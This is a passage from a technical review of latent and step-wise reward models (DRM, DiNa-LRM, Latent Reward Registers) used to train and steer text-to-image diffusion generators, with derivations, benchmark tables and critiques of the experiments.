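$$A_t^i = \frac{r(x_t^i) - \text{mean}\big(r(x_t^1), \dots, r(x_t^k)\big)}{\text{std}\big(r(x_t^1), \dots, r(x_t^k)\big)}$$

The candidates share a parent, as in SPO and LPO, but Step-GRPO learns from all of them, not just the best and worst.

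Here is an example with three candidates and invented scores:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at an early step | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Advantage | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| Score at a late step | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.803 |
| Advantage | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |

At the early step, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.37. Candidate A's advantage is therefore 0.4 divided by 0.37, or 1.07. Training makes the move to A more likely, the move to B slightly more likely and the move to C less likely.

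At the late step, the gaps and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so the advantages are the same. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the early gap between A and C means that about 71% of people would prefer the image behind A, while the late gap means that 50.2% would.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several combinations of scorer and algorithm, and used three existing scorers as judges:

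| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| PickScore with GRPO | 1.14 | 16.94 | 9.64 |
| HPSv3 with GRPO | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| DRM with GRPO | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| DRM with Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

Step-GRPO comes first in every column, but most of the improvement was already there without it. Of the 1.33 points gained on HPSv3, DRM with ordinary GRPO accounts for 1.12. (The PickScore values are evidently on a different scale from those in the SPO and LPO papers, where much older generators scored above 20.)

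The generator trained to maximise HPSv3 got a lower HPSv3 score than the one trained with DRM. This is odd, because a run that optimises a score directly should normally do best on that score. DRM may be a better training signal, but perhaps the HPSv3 run stopped early or needed different settings.

The judges aren't independent of DRM either. DRM was trained on data from HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, the same datasets used to train HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward. If the labels favour saturated colours, for example, DRM and all three judges could share that bias, and over-optimisation would look like improvement. Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators.

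GenEval is a better check because it doesn't rely on a preference model. Step-GRPO raised the overall score from 0.63 to 0.78, and the score for counting from 0.50 to 0.80. Savani and colleagues trained the same generator with PickScore as the reward and got 0.68 with Flow-GRPO and 0.71 with their step-wise method. The DRM paper has no GenEval result for DRM with ordinary GRPO, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the scorer and how much from the step-wise rewards.

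Zhang and colleagues report that Step-GRPO also converged faster than GRPO, in 2.5 times fewer training steps and about 3.5 times fewer GPU-hours, with both using 24 samples per update. These figures come from reward curves for generators trained with DRM, so they measure how quickly DRM's reward rose, which may not match how quickly the images improved. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) follows the gradient of a step-wise score instead of using sampled candidates.

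### Choosing a path at generation time

DRM can also improve images without any training of the generator. In step-wise sampling, the sampler draws $k$ candidates at every step, DRM scores them, and generation continues from the highest-scoring one. These are the results over 50 steps:

| Candidates per step | Seconds per image | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
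| 2 | 5.63 | 1.08 | 16.84 | 9.02 |
| 4 | 7.75 | 1.14 | 16.81 | 9.32 |
| 6 | 9.83 | 1.15 | 16.93 | 9.49 |

Sampling with six candidates takes 3.4 times as long as ordinary sampling and brings ImageReward and PickScore close to the levels reached by GRPO training. HPSv3 improves less. A measure of how different the images look rose from 0.650 to 0.662, so the selection didn't noticeably reduce variety.

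The obvious alternative is to generate three complete images, which would take about 8.6 seconds, and keep the one a scorer rates highest. Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison, so the table shows that extra computation helps, but not that choosing at every step is the best way to use it.

### Small gaps made large

The late step in the invented example shows a general weakness of dividing by the standard deviation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage". They show that the gradient is inversely proportional to the spread of scores in the group, and blame this for generators drifting towards oversaturated or unnaturally dark images while their rewards keep rising.

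Their evidence concerns scores for finished images. Step-GRPO is probably more vulnerable to this problem, because its candidates differ by only one step. The score gaps between candidates can be small early in generation, when there is little evidence to tell them apart, and late in generation, when they are almost the same.

If a tiny gap between scores is due to chance, the resulting updates cancel on average and only slow training. A consistent bias is more dangerous. If DRM gives a very slightly higher score to the candidate with more contrast, normalisation turns that small difference into a full-sized update towards higher contrast, step after step.

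The sampler further increases the influence of late steps. *TempFlow-GRPO* derives the factor that multiplies each step's gradient under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. With equal step sizes, this factor is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, so it is nine times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. *TempFlow-GRPO* corrects for this by giving noisier steps more weight. Zhang and colleagues use the same noise schedule but describe no such correction.

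*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proposes subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the invented example, that would make the late advantages a hundred times smaller than the early ones. Wang and colleagues instead replace each image's score with the share of the other images in its group that it beats in pairwise comparisons. This would not help with near-identical candidates if the judge always has to pick a winner, because three candidates ranked consistently get win rates of 1, 0.5 and 0 however close they are.

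Researchers disagree about how much harm separate normalisation does. *BranchGRPO* (2025) defends it on the grounds that rewards are comparable only between states with the same noise level. Savani and colleagues compared it with normalising over all steps together and found that separate normalisation slowed learning but led to a similar final reward. Their groups contained whole trajectories, which differ from each other more than candidates from one parent do.

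With two candidates, normalisation turns any gap between their rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, so the size of the gap has no effect. In DRM's experiments, Step-GRPO with two candidates still learned faster than ordinary GRPO. The order of the candidates must therefore carry useful information on average, though it could do harm at particular steps.

### Does the best next state lead to the best image?

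Step-GRPO rewards a candidate for its current score, regardless of what happens to it later. DRM's score would still account for the later steps if it were the average reward of all the finished images that the current generator could make from that candidate.

Savani and colleagues reward the gain in score from one step to the next, rather than each step's score, because rewarding the scores directly could lead training to favour high-scoring intermediate states over good final images. When candidates share a parent, both rewards give the same advantages, because subtracting the parent's score from every candidate lowers the group's mean by the same amount.

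Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, raise a harder objection, that a step can also affect later rewards. They finished images deterministically from successive states of a trajectory and found that the rewards often fell and then recovered. They give the steps that reversed the trend extra credit for their delayed effects. But even a perfect estimate of the average final reward would rise and fall as the sampler drew good or bad noise, so a recovery alone doesn't prove that an earlier step caused it.

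A more direct test would be to finish each candidate several times and check whether DRM had ranked them correctly. TailorPO's developers ran a similar check on their step-wise scores, but the DRM paper doesn't include one. *TempFlow-GRPO* doesn't need this check because it completes every branch and scores the finished image. Zhang and colleagues object to the extra sampling this requires, but they don't compare the two methods.

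In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a latent scorer on steps 50 to 950, using images paired with correct and deliberately altered prompts. They found its scores most reliable around step 602. During GRPO training, they therefore run noisier latents forward to that step without adding randomness, and score them there. This requires extra passes through the generator, but avoids decoding the image or relying on scores from the noisiest states.

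## DiNa-LRM: less confidence at higher noise

LRM and DRM convert a reward gap into a win probability the same way at every noise level. Liu and colleagues think a gap should count for less at higher noise, where less of the image is visible, and they build this into the loss for their scorer, DiNa-LRM (Diffusion-Native Latent Reward Model).

DiNa-LRM scores finished samples, as HPSv3 does, whereas LRM and DRM rank intermediate states. DiNa-LRM still adds noise to a finished latent before scoring it, because its backbone, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, was trained on noisy latents. The default noise level for scoring is $t = 0.4$.

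### From a reward gap to a loss

The likelihood is Thurstone's, which adds a Gaussian error to each image's score. In DiNa-LRM the variance of that error grows with the noise level:

$$s_t^2 = 2t^2 + 0.01$$

The 0.01 covers disagreement about clean images, and $2t^2$ represents the evidence that noise hides. Liu and colleagues chose both constants empirically. The difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one, so the predicted chance that the winner beats the loser is

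$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r_w - r_l}{\sqrt{4t^2 + 0.02}}\right)$$

At $t = 0$ the divisor is 0.14, so a reward gap of 0.2 is 1.41 standard deviations wide and the winner's chance is about 0.92. For the same gap, the chance drops to 0.58 at $t = 0.5$, where the divisor is 1.01, and to 0.54 at $t = 0.9$, where the divisor is 1.81.

The last step turns this probability into a loss. Bradley-Terry training would take minus its logarithm, but DiNa-LRM uses the fidelity loss, which for a labelled winner is

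$$L = 1 - \sqrt{P}$$

This loss is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer and 1 when it is certain of the wrong one. *FRank* (Tsai, Liu and colleagues, 2006) introduced it for ranking web search results, partly because it has a finite maximum. Zhang, Ma and colleagues applied it to image scoring in *Uncertainty-Aware Blind Image Quality Assessment in the Laboratory and Wild* (2020), arguing that the usual log loss has no upper limit and can over-penalise hard examples. Liu and colleagues took it from *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (2025), which combines it with a Thurstone model that gives every image a variance of 1.

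Differentiating the loss gives the pull of a pair on its two scores. With $q$ for the gap divided by $\sqrt{4t^2 + 0.02}$ and $\varphi$ for the normal density, the pull is

$$\frac{\varphi(q)}{2\sqrt{\Phi(q)}\,\sqrt{4t^2 + 0.02}}$$

For two scores that differ by 0.2, this works out as follows:

| Noise level | Chance for the winner | Loss | Pull | Pull if the scorer has the order wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
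| 0 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The noisier pairs have a larger loss but a smaller gradient. For two images with equal scores, the gradient at $t = 0.9$ is about a thirteenth of the gradient at $t = 0$. Liu and colleagues use this to limit the uninformative gradients from very noisy pairs.

Because the fidelity loss is bounded, the gradient from a misranked pair peaks when the scorer is wrong by about 0.6 times the divisor, then falls toward zero. Under log-likelihood, it keeps growing as the gap widens. Suppose the scorer rates the labelled loser a full point above the winner. At $t = 0$ the gradient is almost zero, so a wrong label does little harm, but if the label is right, the scorer's mistake goes uncorrected. At $t = 0.5$ the same pair has a gradient of magnitude 0.30, and since one network handles all noise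 levels, a correction made there may carry over to $t = 0$.

The fidelity loss also changes what the probability means. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer image A, and each label records one person's choice. The average loss is then

$$1 - q\sqrt{P} - (1-q)\sqrt{1-P}$$

and it is smallest when

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2$$

DiNa-LRM's loss is lowest when the predicted odds equal the square of the true odds. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 88%, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at 73%. Zhang, Ma and colleagues avoided this by training on probabilities computed from many ratings of each image, which makes the true share the best prediction. DiNa-LRM trains on yes-or-no labels, so its loss raises confidence at every noise level, while its likelihood lowers confidence at high noise. Neither effect changes which image ranks higher.

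### Can the scorer cancel the variance?

The network receives $t$ as an input, so it could in principle learn to multiply its scores by a factor that grows with noise. If score gaps were 13 times as wide at $t = 0.9$ as at $t = 0$, the original probabilities would be restored exactly. Zhang, Ma and colleagues describe a related ambiguity in scorers that learn both a score and its standard deviation: multiplying both by the same number leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

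An appendix by Liu and colleagues makes it possible to check whether this happens. They scored 1,000 HPDv3 test pairs ten times each at several noise levels and recorded the average gap between the preferred image and the other one. Dividing by the likelihood's own scale shows how much confidence those gaps express:

| Noise level | Average gap | Divisor | Chance implied by the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
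| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 0.81 |

From the first row to the last, the divisor grows about 11-fold and the scorer's average gap about 5-fold. The wider gaps offset much of the extra variance, but confidence still falls with noise, as it should when less of the image is visible. A scorer with a fixed variance would probably become less confident too, because its gaps would shrink, but Liu and colleagues don't report those gaps.

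The variance term therefore looks more like a regulariser than a limit on what the scorer can express, since it mainly changes how training proceeds. Early in training, when all gaps are small, noisy pairs influence the shared weights much less than clean ones. The network can become confident about noisy latents only by learning to produce larger scores for them. As a result, gaps from different noise levels aren't comparable. A gap of 0.2 is strong evidence at $t = 0$ and almost none at $t = 0.9$.

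### The same noise for both images

DiNa-LRM's training adds one noise array to both images in a pair, as SPO's does, so the noise drops out of the difference between the latents:

$$x_t^w - x_t^l = (1-t)\,(x_0^w - x_0^l)$$

With separate noise arrays, the difference would also contain $t(\varepsilon^w - \varepsilon^l)$. At $t = 0.9$, this term has a standard deviation of 1.27 in every entry of the latent, while the clean difference shrinks to a tenth of its size. The noise could easily make one image look better or worse than the other.

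A reward model has to score one image at a time, so the network can't subtract one latent from the other and divide by $1 - t$, which would recover the clean difference exactly at any noise level below 1. The noise would still cancel if the score were a weighted sum of the latent's entries, because it would then add the same amount to both scores. But a deep network is far from a weighted sum, so the same patch of noise may change one score much more than the other, for example when it covers a badly drawn hand in one image and empty sky in the other.

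Sharing the noise also does not fit well with the likelihood's assumption that the two errors are independent. Liu and colleagues report no run with separate noise, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

At test time, the score of a single image still depends on the random noise added to it. In the same repeated measurements, the ranking of a pair differed from its most frequent result in 2.3% of draws at $t = 0.4$ and 6.3% at $t = 0.8$. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores are reliable, but the test shows only that they are repeatable, since a scorer that always made the same mistake would also pass.

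### Which change raised accuracy?

The scoring layers combine features from several depths of the backbone, adjusted for the noise level. Liu and colleagues trained them, together with small added weight matrices in the backbone, on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3. They then tested variants on four sets of finished images: ImageReward, HPDv2, HPDv3 and GenAI-Bench. The gains were very uneven, so the table gives HPDv2 separately:

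| Training | Noise levels combined at test time | HPDv2 | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean latents only, fixed variance | 1 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 64.9 |
| Noise level 0.7 only, fixed variance | 1 | 73.8 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| Random noise levels, fixed variance | 1 | 78.7 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Random noise levels, fixed variance | 3 | 78.2 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| Random noise levels, variance grows with noise | 1 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 71.5 |
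| Random noise levels, variance grows with noise | 3 | 84.3 | 68.5 | 72.5 |

Training on random noise levels accounts for 5.8 of the 7.6 points of improvement. Nearly all of that gain is on HPDv2, whose images come from older generators. The scorer trained only on clean latents reached 74.4% on HPDv3, almost as high as any other version, but was not far above chance on HPDv2. It may have learned fine textures that identify HPDv3's generators and predict their rank there but not elsewhere. Noise would hide such textures and force the network to use broader features. Part of the deficit could also come from the test setup, because if Liu and colleagues used their default test noise level of 0.4 for this version too, it had to score noisy latents after training only on clean ones.

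The noise-dependent variance, DiNa-LRM's main theoretical idea, adds 0.8 points on average. That gain also comes from HPDv2, and the average of the other three sets doesn't improve. Two more runs kept the new variance but drew more of the training noise from the high or the low end of the range. They averaged 70.6% and 70.9%, about the same as the fixed variance with uniform noise, so the choice of noise distribution matters as much as the variance term. Switching from the fixed to the noise-dependent variance also changes the overall scale of the likelihood, because the fixed variance was 0.25 per image, while $2t^2 + 0.01$ averages 0.68 over all noise levels.

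Combining noise levels at test time means adding noise to the image at levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, running each version through the backbone, and giving all the features to the scoring layers at once. This takes about three times the backbone computation. Combining levels gained a point with the new variance but lost 0.3 points with the fixed one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the new variance encourages the network to learn different features at different noise levels, which would make combining them more useful.

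The number of backbone layers had a larger effect than either of these. Using 8 layers instead of 12 lowered the average from 71.5% to 68.1%, and using 20 raised it to 72.8%.

### A variance for each latent

DiNa-LRM assigns the same variance to every image at a given noise level. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* that one latent may already show a clear subject while another at the same level is still ambiguous. Their scorer, SURE-LRM, keeps the $2t^2$ term and adds a variance that the network predicts for each latent. HPSv3 does something similar for clean images.

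On three matching backbones, SURE-LRM averaged 72.1% accuracy and DiNa-LRM 70.5%. The extra variance was hard to train, and with log-likelihood alone, accuracy was 52.0%, close to guessing. Li and colleagues reached 73.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by adding penalties for large variances, for large scores and for winners that lead by too little, so the comparison with DiNa-LRM tests several changes at once. The predicted variance seems informative, since discarding the more uncertain half of 2,000 pairs raised accuracy from 79.4% to 90.1%, but those pairs came from the training data.

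### Comparison with scorers of clean images

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, took a simpler approach. They turned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with about 8 billion parameters, into a scorer with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and trained it on latents with only 0.5% noise. The table below also includes UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that judges both images and videos. These are accuracies on finished images, in percent:

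| Scorer | Backbone | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 65.3 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| UnifiedReward | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 63.8 | 83.1 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
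| LRM | SDXL | 60.4 | 71.2 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 |
| DiNa-LRM | SDXL | 60.9 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 71.6 |
| DiNa-LRM | SD 3.5 Medium | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, 3 noise levels | SD 3.5 Medium | 61.8 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| SURE-LRM | SD 3.5 Medium | 61.9 | 83.9 | 75.1 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| DRM | SD 3.5 Medium | 64.1 | 82.2 | 74.0 | – | – |
| DiT-Reward | SD 3.5 Large | 67.0 | 85.6 | 77.6 | – | – |

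The last three rows come from the papers that introduced those scorers, and the other rows come from Liu and colleagues. Feng and colleagues compare several latent scorers at high noise.

HPSv3 leads DiNa-LRM by 3.3 points on average, but it has a larger backbone and was trained on nearly twice as many pairs. Half of the lead comes from the ImageReward test set, and HPSv3 was trained on 120,000 ImageReward pairs while DiNa-LRM was trained on none. Training on such pairs improves scores on that test set considerably. When Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's network on one older data set at a time, it scored 65.5% on the ImageReward test set after training on ImageReward pairs and 62.6% after training on HPDv2 pairs. On HPDv3, which supplied training data for both scorers, HPSv3 leads by only one point.

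The comparison with LRM, by contrast, is confounded in DiNa-LRM's favor. With the same SDXL backbone, DiNa-LRM is almost ten points more accurate, which Liu and colleagues take as support for their loss. But LRM was trained on Pick-a-Pic, whose images come from older generators. LRM trails most, by 21 points, on HPDv3, the source of DiNa-LRM's training data. On ImageReward, which neither scorer was trained on, they are half a point apart. LRM is also not mainly intended for scoring clean images.

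DRM is a more informative comparison. It has the same backbone as DiNa-LRM and also trains on random noise levels, but it uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When Zhang and colleagues tested DRM, it did about as well as DiNa-LRM on HPDv2 and one point worse on HPDv3. It did nearly four points better on ImageReward, though it had trained on ImageReward data. The two scorers differ in other ways, but these results give little reason to think that DiNa-LRM's accuracy depends on its special likelihood.

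When Yang and colleagues applied their recipe to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored 57.9% on ImageReward, 79.7% on HPDv2 and 71.5% on HPDv3, lower than both DRM and DiNa-LRM on all three. This fits the ablation in which random noise levels helped most. But with the Large backbone, the same recipe beat HPSv3 on the same mixture of training data, so noisy training isn't necessary for a strong clean-image scorer.

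Liu and colleagues found no such benefit from size. DiNa-LRM averaged 69.9% with the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev, lower than with the much smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They hadn't searched for the best layers in the larger models. They also trained only small added matrices, while Yang and colleagues trained the whole backbone.

### Training a generator with DiNa-LRM

Liu and colleagues tested DiNa-LRM as a training signal by using it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Reward Feedback Learning. The procedure adds noise at level 0.4 to the predicted clean latent, DiNa-LRM scores the result, and the gradient reaches the generator without passing through the decoder. A second run with the same settings used HPSv3 to score decoded images. They used PickScore for evaluation, which was fairly independent of DiNa-LRM because DiNa-LRM had not trained on Pick-a-Pic's comparisons.

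Over 150 steps, PickScore rose faster with DiNa-LRM as the reward than with HPSv3. Both runs used the same learning rate, which may have suited one reward better than the other. A DiNa-LRM built on the Medium model also improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which uses the same latent space.

The saving in computation is clearer. For one training step at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, DiNa-LRM used 51.4% less peak memory than HPSv3 and needed 71.1% less computation for the reward. Part of this saving comes from DiNa-LRM's smaller network. To measure the effect of skipping pixels separately, Yang and colleagues ran one scorer, DiT-Reward, both ways on 512-pixel images. It needed 27.2 GB of memory and 154 milliseconds per image when it started from pixels, and 16.1 GB and 54 milliseconds when it received latents directly.

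Longer training led to over-optimisation. In a run with a fast variant of Flow-GRPO, PickScore at first rose with DiNa-LRM's score, then stagnated or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and drifting towards an anime style when the prompt named no style. Liu and colleagues traced the added people to the scorer, which tends to rate images with people in them higher. They also noticed that it rates an attractive image with small errors above a plainer one that follows the prompt exactly. Penalties that keep the generator close to its starting point delayed these problems.

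Yang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a generator with DiT-Reward. After about a thousand steps, the generator began to produce spurious faces and muted colours. A generator trained with HPSv3 broke down at a similar stage, but with exaggerated saturation and contrast. Both reward models were trained on the same data, so their backbones probably contributed to the difference.

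Li and colleagues reproduced the problem in a Reward Feedback Learning run with DiNa-LRM, where DiNa-LRM's score kept rising after HPSv3's had begun to fall. In a run with SURE-LRM, its score and HPSv3's rose together for longer. That run also gave less weight to uncertain rewards and sent feedback to several generation steps, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the better scorer.

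## Latent Reward Registers: reading rewards from a frozen generator

LRM and DRM retrain a copy of the generator's network to produce scores, so a system that scores images while it generates them has to hold two large networks in memory. Feng and colleagues instead get the score from the generator itself. Their Latent Reward Registers are extra tokens that collect information inside the network as it denoises, without changing its output. Unusually, the training labels are rankings by existing reward models rather than human choices.

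### Tokens that change nothing

A diffusion transformer represents the noisy latent and the prompt as a list of vectors called tokens, which pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer that computes a query, a key and a value for every token. For each token, the layer then takes a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys more closely match the token's query.

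Feng and colleagues add 32 learned tokens, the registers, which have no position in the image. In the first 12 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, or the first 8 of FLUX.1-dev, the registers gather information from the image tokens, the text tokens and each other:

$$Q \;\rightarrow\; Q + \gamma_t\,\mathrm{Attn}(Q W,\,K,\,V)\,W_O$$

Here $Q$ holds the registers, and $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of all the tokens. The query matrix $W$ is the only new part, and every block shares it. The frozen generator supplies the rest, including the gate $\gamma_t$, which depends on the noise level. Image and text tokens never attend to the registers, so adding registers doesn't change the velocity the generator predicts. A small readout network then combines the registers with averaged features from three of the blocks and returns a score.

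Removing the registers lowered average accuracy on noisy latents from 68.3% to 64.3%. Dropping the trained query matrix lowered it by about two points, as did sending the registers through the blocks' feed-forward layers as well. The 68.3% comes from adding the scores of two readout heads, the better of which reached 67.9% alone. The paper doesn't report whether the reduced versions also had two heads, so the four-point drop may slightly overstate the effect of removing the registers.

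### Labels from other reward models

The training data has 30,652 prompts with four images each, which allows up to about 184,000 same-prompt pairs. One readout head has HPSv3 as its teacher and the other has ImageReward. For each head, the winner of a pair is the image its teacher scores higher. Both images get the same noise. The loss is the Thurstone ranking loss from DiNa-LRM, whose variance grows with the noise level.

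This makes labels easy to produce for images from any generator, and the teacher's labels never contradict each other as those from a crowd of annotators do. But each label records only which score was higher, not by how much. If HPSv3 scores two images 5.00 and 5.01, it predicts that people would split almost evenly, yet the pair gets the same label as one scored 1 and 5. Feng and colleagues therefore say that the registers' score keeps the teacher's order but is not a calibrated reward. Using the teacher's predicted win probability as the target would have kept some information about the size of the gap.

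The difference matters more for noisy latents. In the earlier example, a noisy latent was equally likely to become an image scoring 3 or one scoring −1, and was compared with a fixed image scoring 0. With human votes as labels, the best gap was 0.45. The teacher always ranks the higher-scoring image first, so the latent wins half the time and the best gap is 0. The registers' score therefore estimates how likely an image is to come out ahead, regardless of the margin.

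The teachers' mistakes also become training labels. HPSv3's ranking differs from the human choice on about a quarter of HPDv3's test pairs, and ImageReward does little better than chance on spatial relations. But a student won't necessarily copy every error. On HPDv3, the head trained on ImageReward's labels picked the human-preferred image 63.2% of the time from very noisy latents, compared with 58.7% for ImageReward itself on the clean images. That head shares its registers with the one trained on HPSv3's labels, which probably helped. Erratic mistakes by a teacher can also average out over many pairs, but a consistent bias, such as favouring saturated colours, would not.

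### Accuracy at high noise

Feng and colleagues tested several latent scorers on 54,170 human-labelled pairs from four test sets. They added noise at $t = 0.8$, where it has four times the weight of the image. These are the accuracies in percent, with the two teachers' results on clean images for reference:

| Scorer | Backbone | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
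| LRM | SDXL | 58.1 | 66.5 | 52.9 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| PAVRM | SD3 Medium | 56.8 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 63.9 |
| Diffusion Probe | SD3 Medium | 58.7 | 75.3 | 68.7 | 57.1 | 65.0 |
| DiNa-LRM | SD3 Medium | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.1 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| Registers, ImageReward head | SD3 Medium | 63.3 | 75.7 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 66.2 |
| Registers, HPSv3 head | SD3 Medium | 61.8 | 78.5 | 70.0 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| Registers, both heads | SD3 Medium | 63.1 | 78.1 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 68.3 |
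| ImageReward, clean images | BLIP | 65.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3, clean images | Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |

PAVRM is a video scorer from *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It is the only baseline that *Latent Reward Registers* marks as re-implemented. It had to be moved from video to an image backbone, so its result may be weak evidence about the original. Diffusion Probe predicts quality from the attention maps of early denoising steps.

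The registers beat DiNa-LRM by 1.8 points on average, though DiNa-LRM is slightly ahead on HPDv2. Part of the lead may come from the teachers' data. Both teachers trained on ImageReward's comparisons and DiNa-LRM did not, so the registers had indirect access to labels like those in the ImageReward test set. GenAI-Bench is a fairer test, and there the HPSv3 head alone leads DiNa-LRM by 2.5 points. LRM's low scores also reflect its older training images.

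According to Feng and colleagues, DiNa-LRM is about as accurate as the registers at low noise, but it loses accuracy sharply as noise increases, while the registers lose less. Both systems use the noise-dependent loss, so the loss alone can't explain DiNa-LRM's sharper drop. The systems differ in their labels, their training images and how they extract features from the backbone, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

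On 800 images, the rank correlation between the heads' scores for noised latents and the teachers' scores for finished images was between 0.76 and 0.83, and it barely changed from $t = 0.2$ to $t = 0.8$. Since noise hides little of the image at $t = 0.2$, most of the disagreement there must arise because the registers copy the teacher imperfectly.

### From a score to a direction

The score is a differentiable function of the noisy latent, so its gradient $g$ gives the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. The length of the gradient means little. Doubling every score would leave all the rankings intact and double the gradient, and the loss also lets the scale of the scores vary between noise levels and between heads. Feng and colleagues therefore discard the length. They divide the gradient by its root-mean-square (RMS), the typical size of its entries, and set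 the size of the correction from the step that the sampler was about to take:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x_{\text{ref}} - x_t)\,\frac{g}{\mathrm{RMS}(g)}$$

Here $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the state the frozen generator would reach from $x_t$ in one ordinary step. If that step changes a typical entry of the latent by 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the correction changes a typical entry by 0.015. To combine two heads, the procedure normalises their gradients before adding them, which stops the head with the larger scale from dominating.

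This corrected step can be used for steering or training. In steering, the sampler continues from $x_{\text{new}}$, and no weights change. In the training procedure, called Reward-Gradient On-Policy Distillation, a trainable copy of the generator produces an image in 10 steps. At each state the copy visits, the frozen generator and the registers compute $x_{\text{new}}$, which becomes the target for the copy's step from that state. The loss is the squared distance between the copy's step and this target. Each of the first nine steps has its own target, so training doesn't require backpropagation through the chain of steps. Where $\alpha$ is 0, the target is the frozen generator's step, so the copy is trained to keep its original behavior.

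As in Step-GRPO, normalising has the drawback of enlarging a tiny gradient to full size even when it is mostly error. The steering schedule uses its largest corrections above $t = 0.8$, where the image is hardest to see, and none below $t = 0.2$, where they could distort fine detail. The early corrections still seem informative, since steering only above $t = 0.8$ kept about 80% of the gain in HPSv3. A control run with corrections of the same size in the direction of classifier-free guidance gained nothing on HPSv3.

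### Gains, image quality and GPU hours

The next table compares methods that all tried to raise HPSv3. MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA are automatic measures of image quality that ignore the prompt.

| Method | SD3 Medium: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA | FLUX.1-dev: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 73.2 | 0.694 | 9.89 | 72.9 | 0.669 |
| Reward Feedback Learning | 10.84 | 67.0 | 0.512 | 12.00 | 56.8 | 0.428 |
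| AlignProp | 11.20 | 68.1 | 0.580 | 11.83 | 59.4 | 0.481 |
| Flow-GRPO | 10.26 | 74.3 | 0.692 | 12.06 | 75.9 | 0.697 |
| Registers, training | 11.57 | 74.9 | 0.726 | 12.38 | 74.4 | 0.648 |
| Registers, steering only | 10.70 | 75.0 | 0.728 | 11.03 | 73.3 | 0.715 |

AlignProp and Reward Feedback Learning both backpropagate the reward into the generator. Both raised HPSv3 but lowered MUSIQ, by 5 to 6 points on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and by 13 to 16 on FLUX.1-dev, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. But when Reward Feedback Learning targeted ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, MUSIQ rose to 75.0, and the ImageReward score of 1.68 was the highest of any method. On FLUX.1-dev, the same method and target lowered MUSIQ to 62.7.

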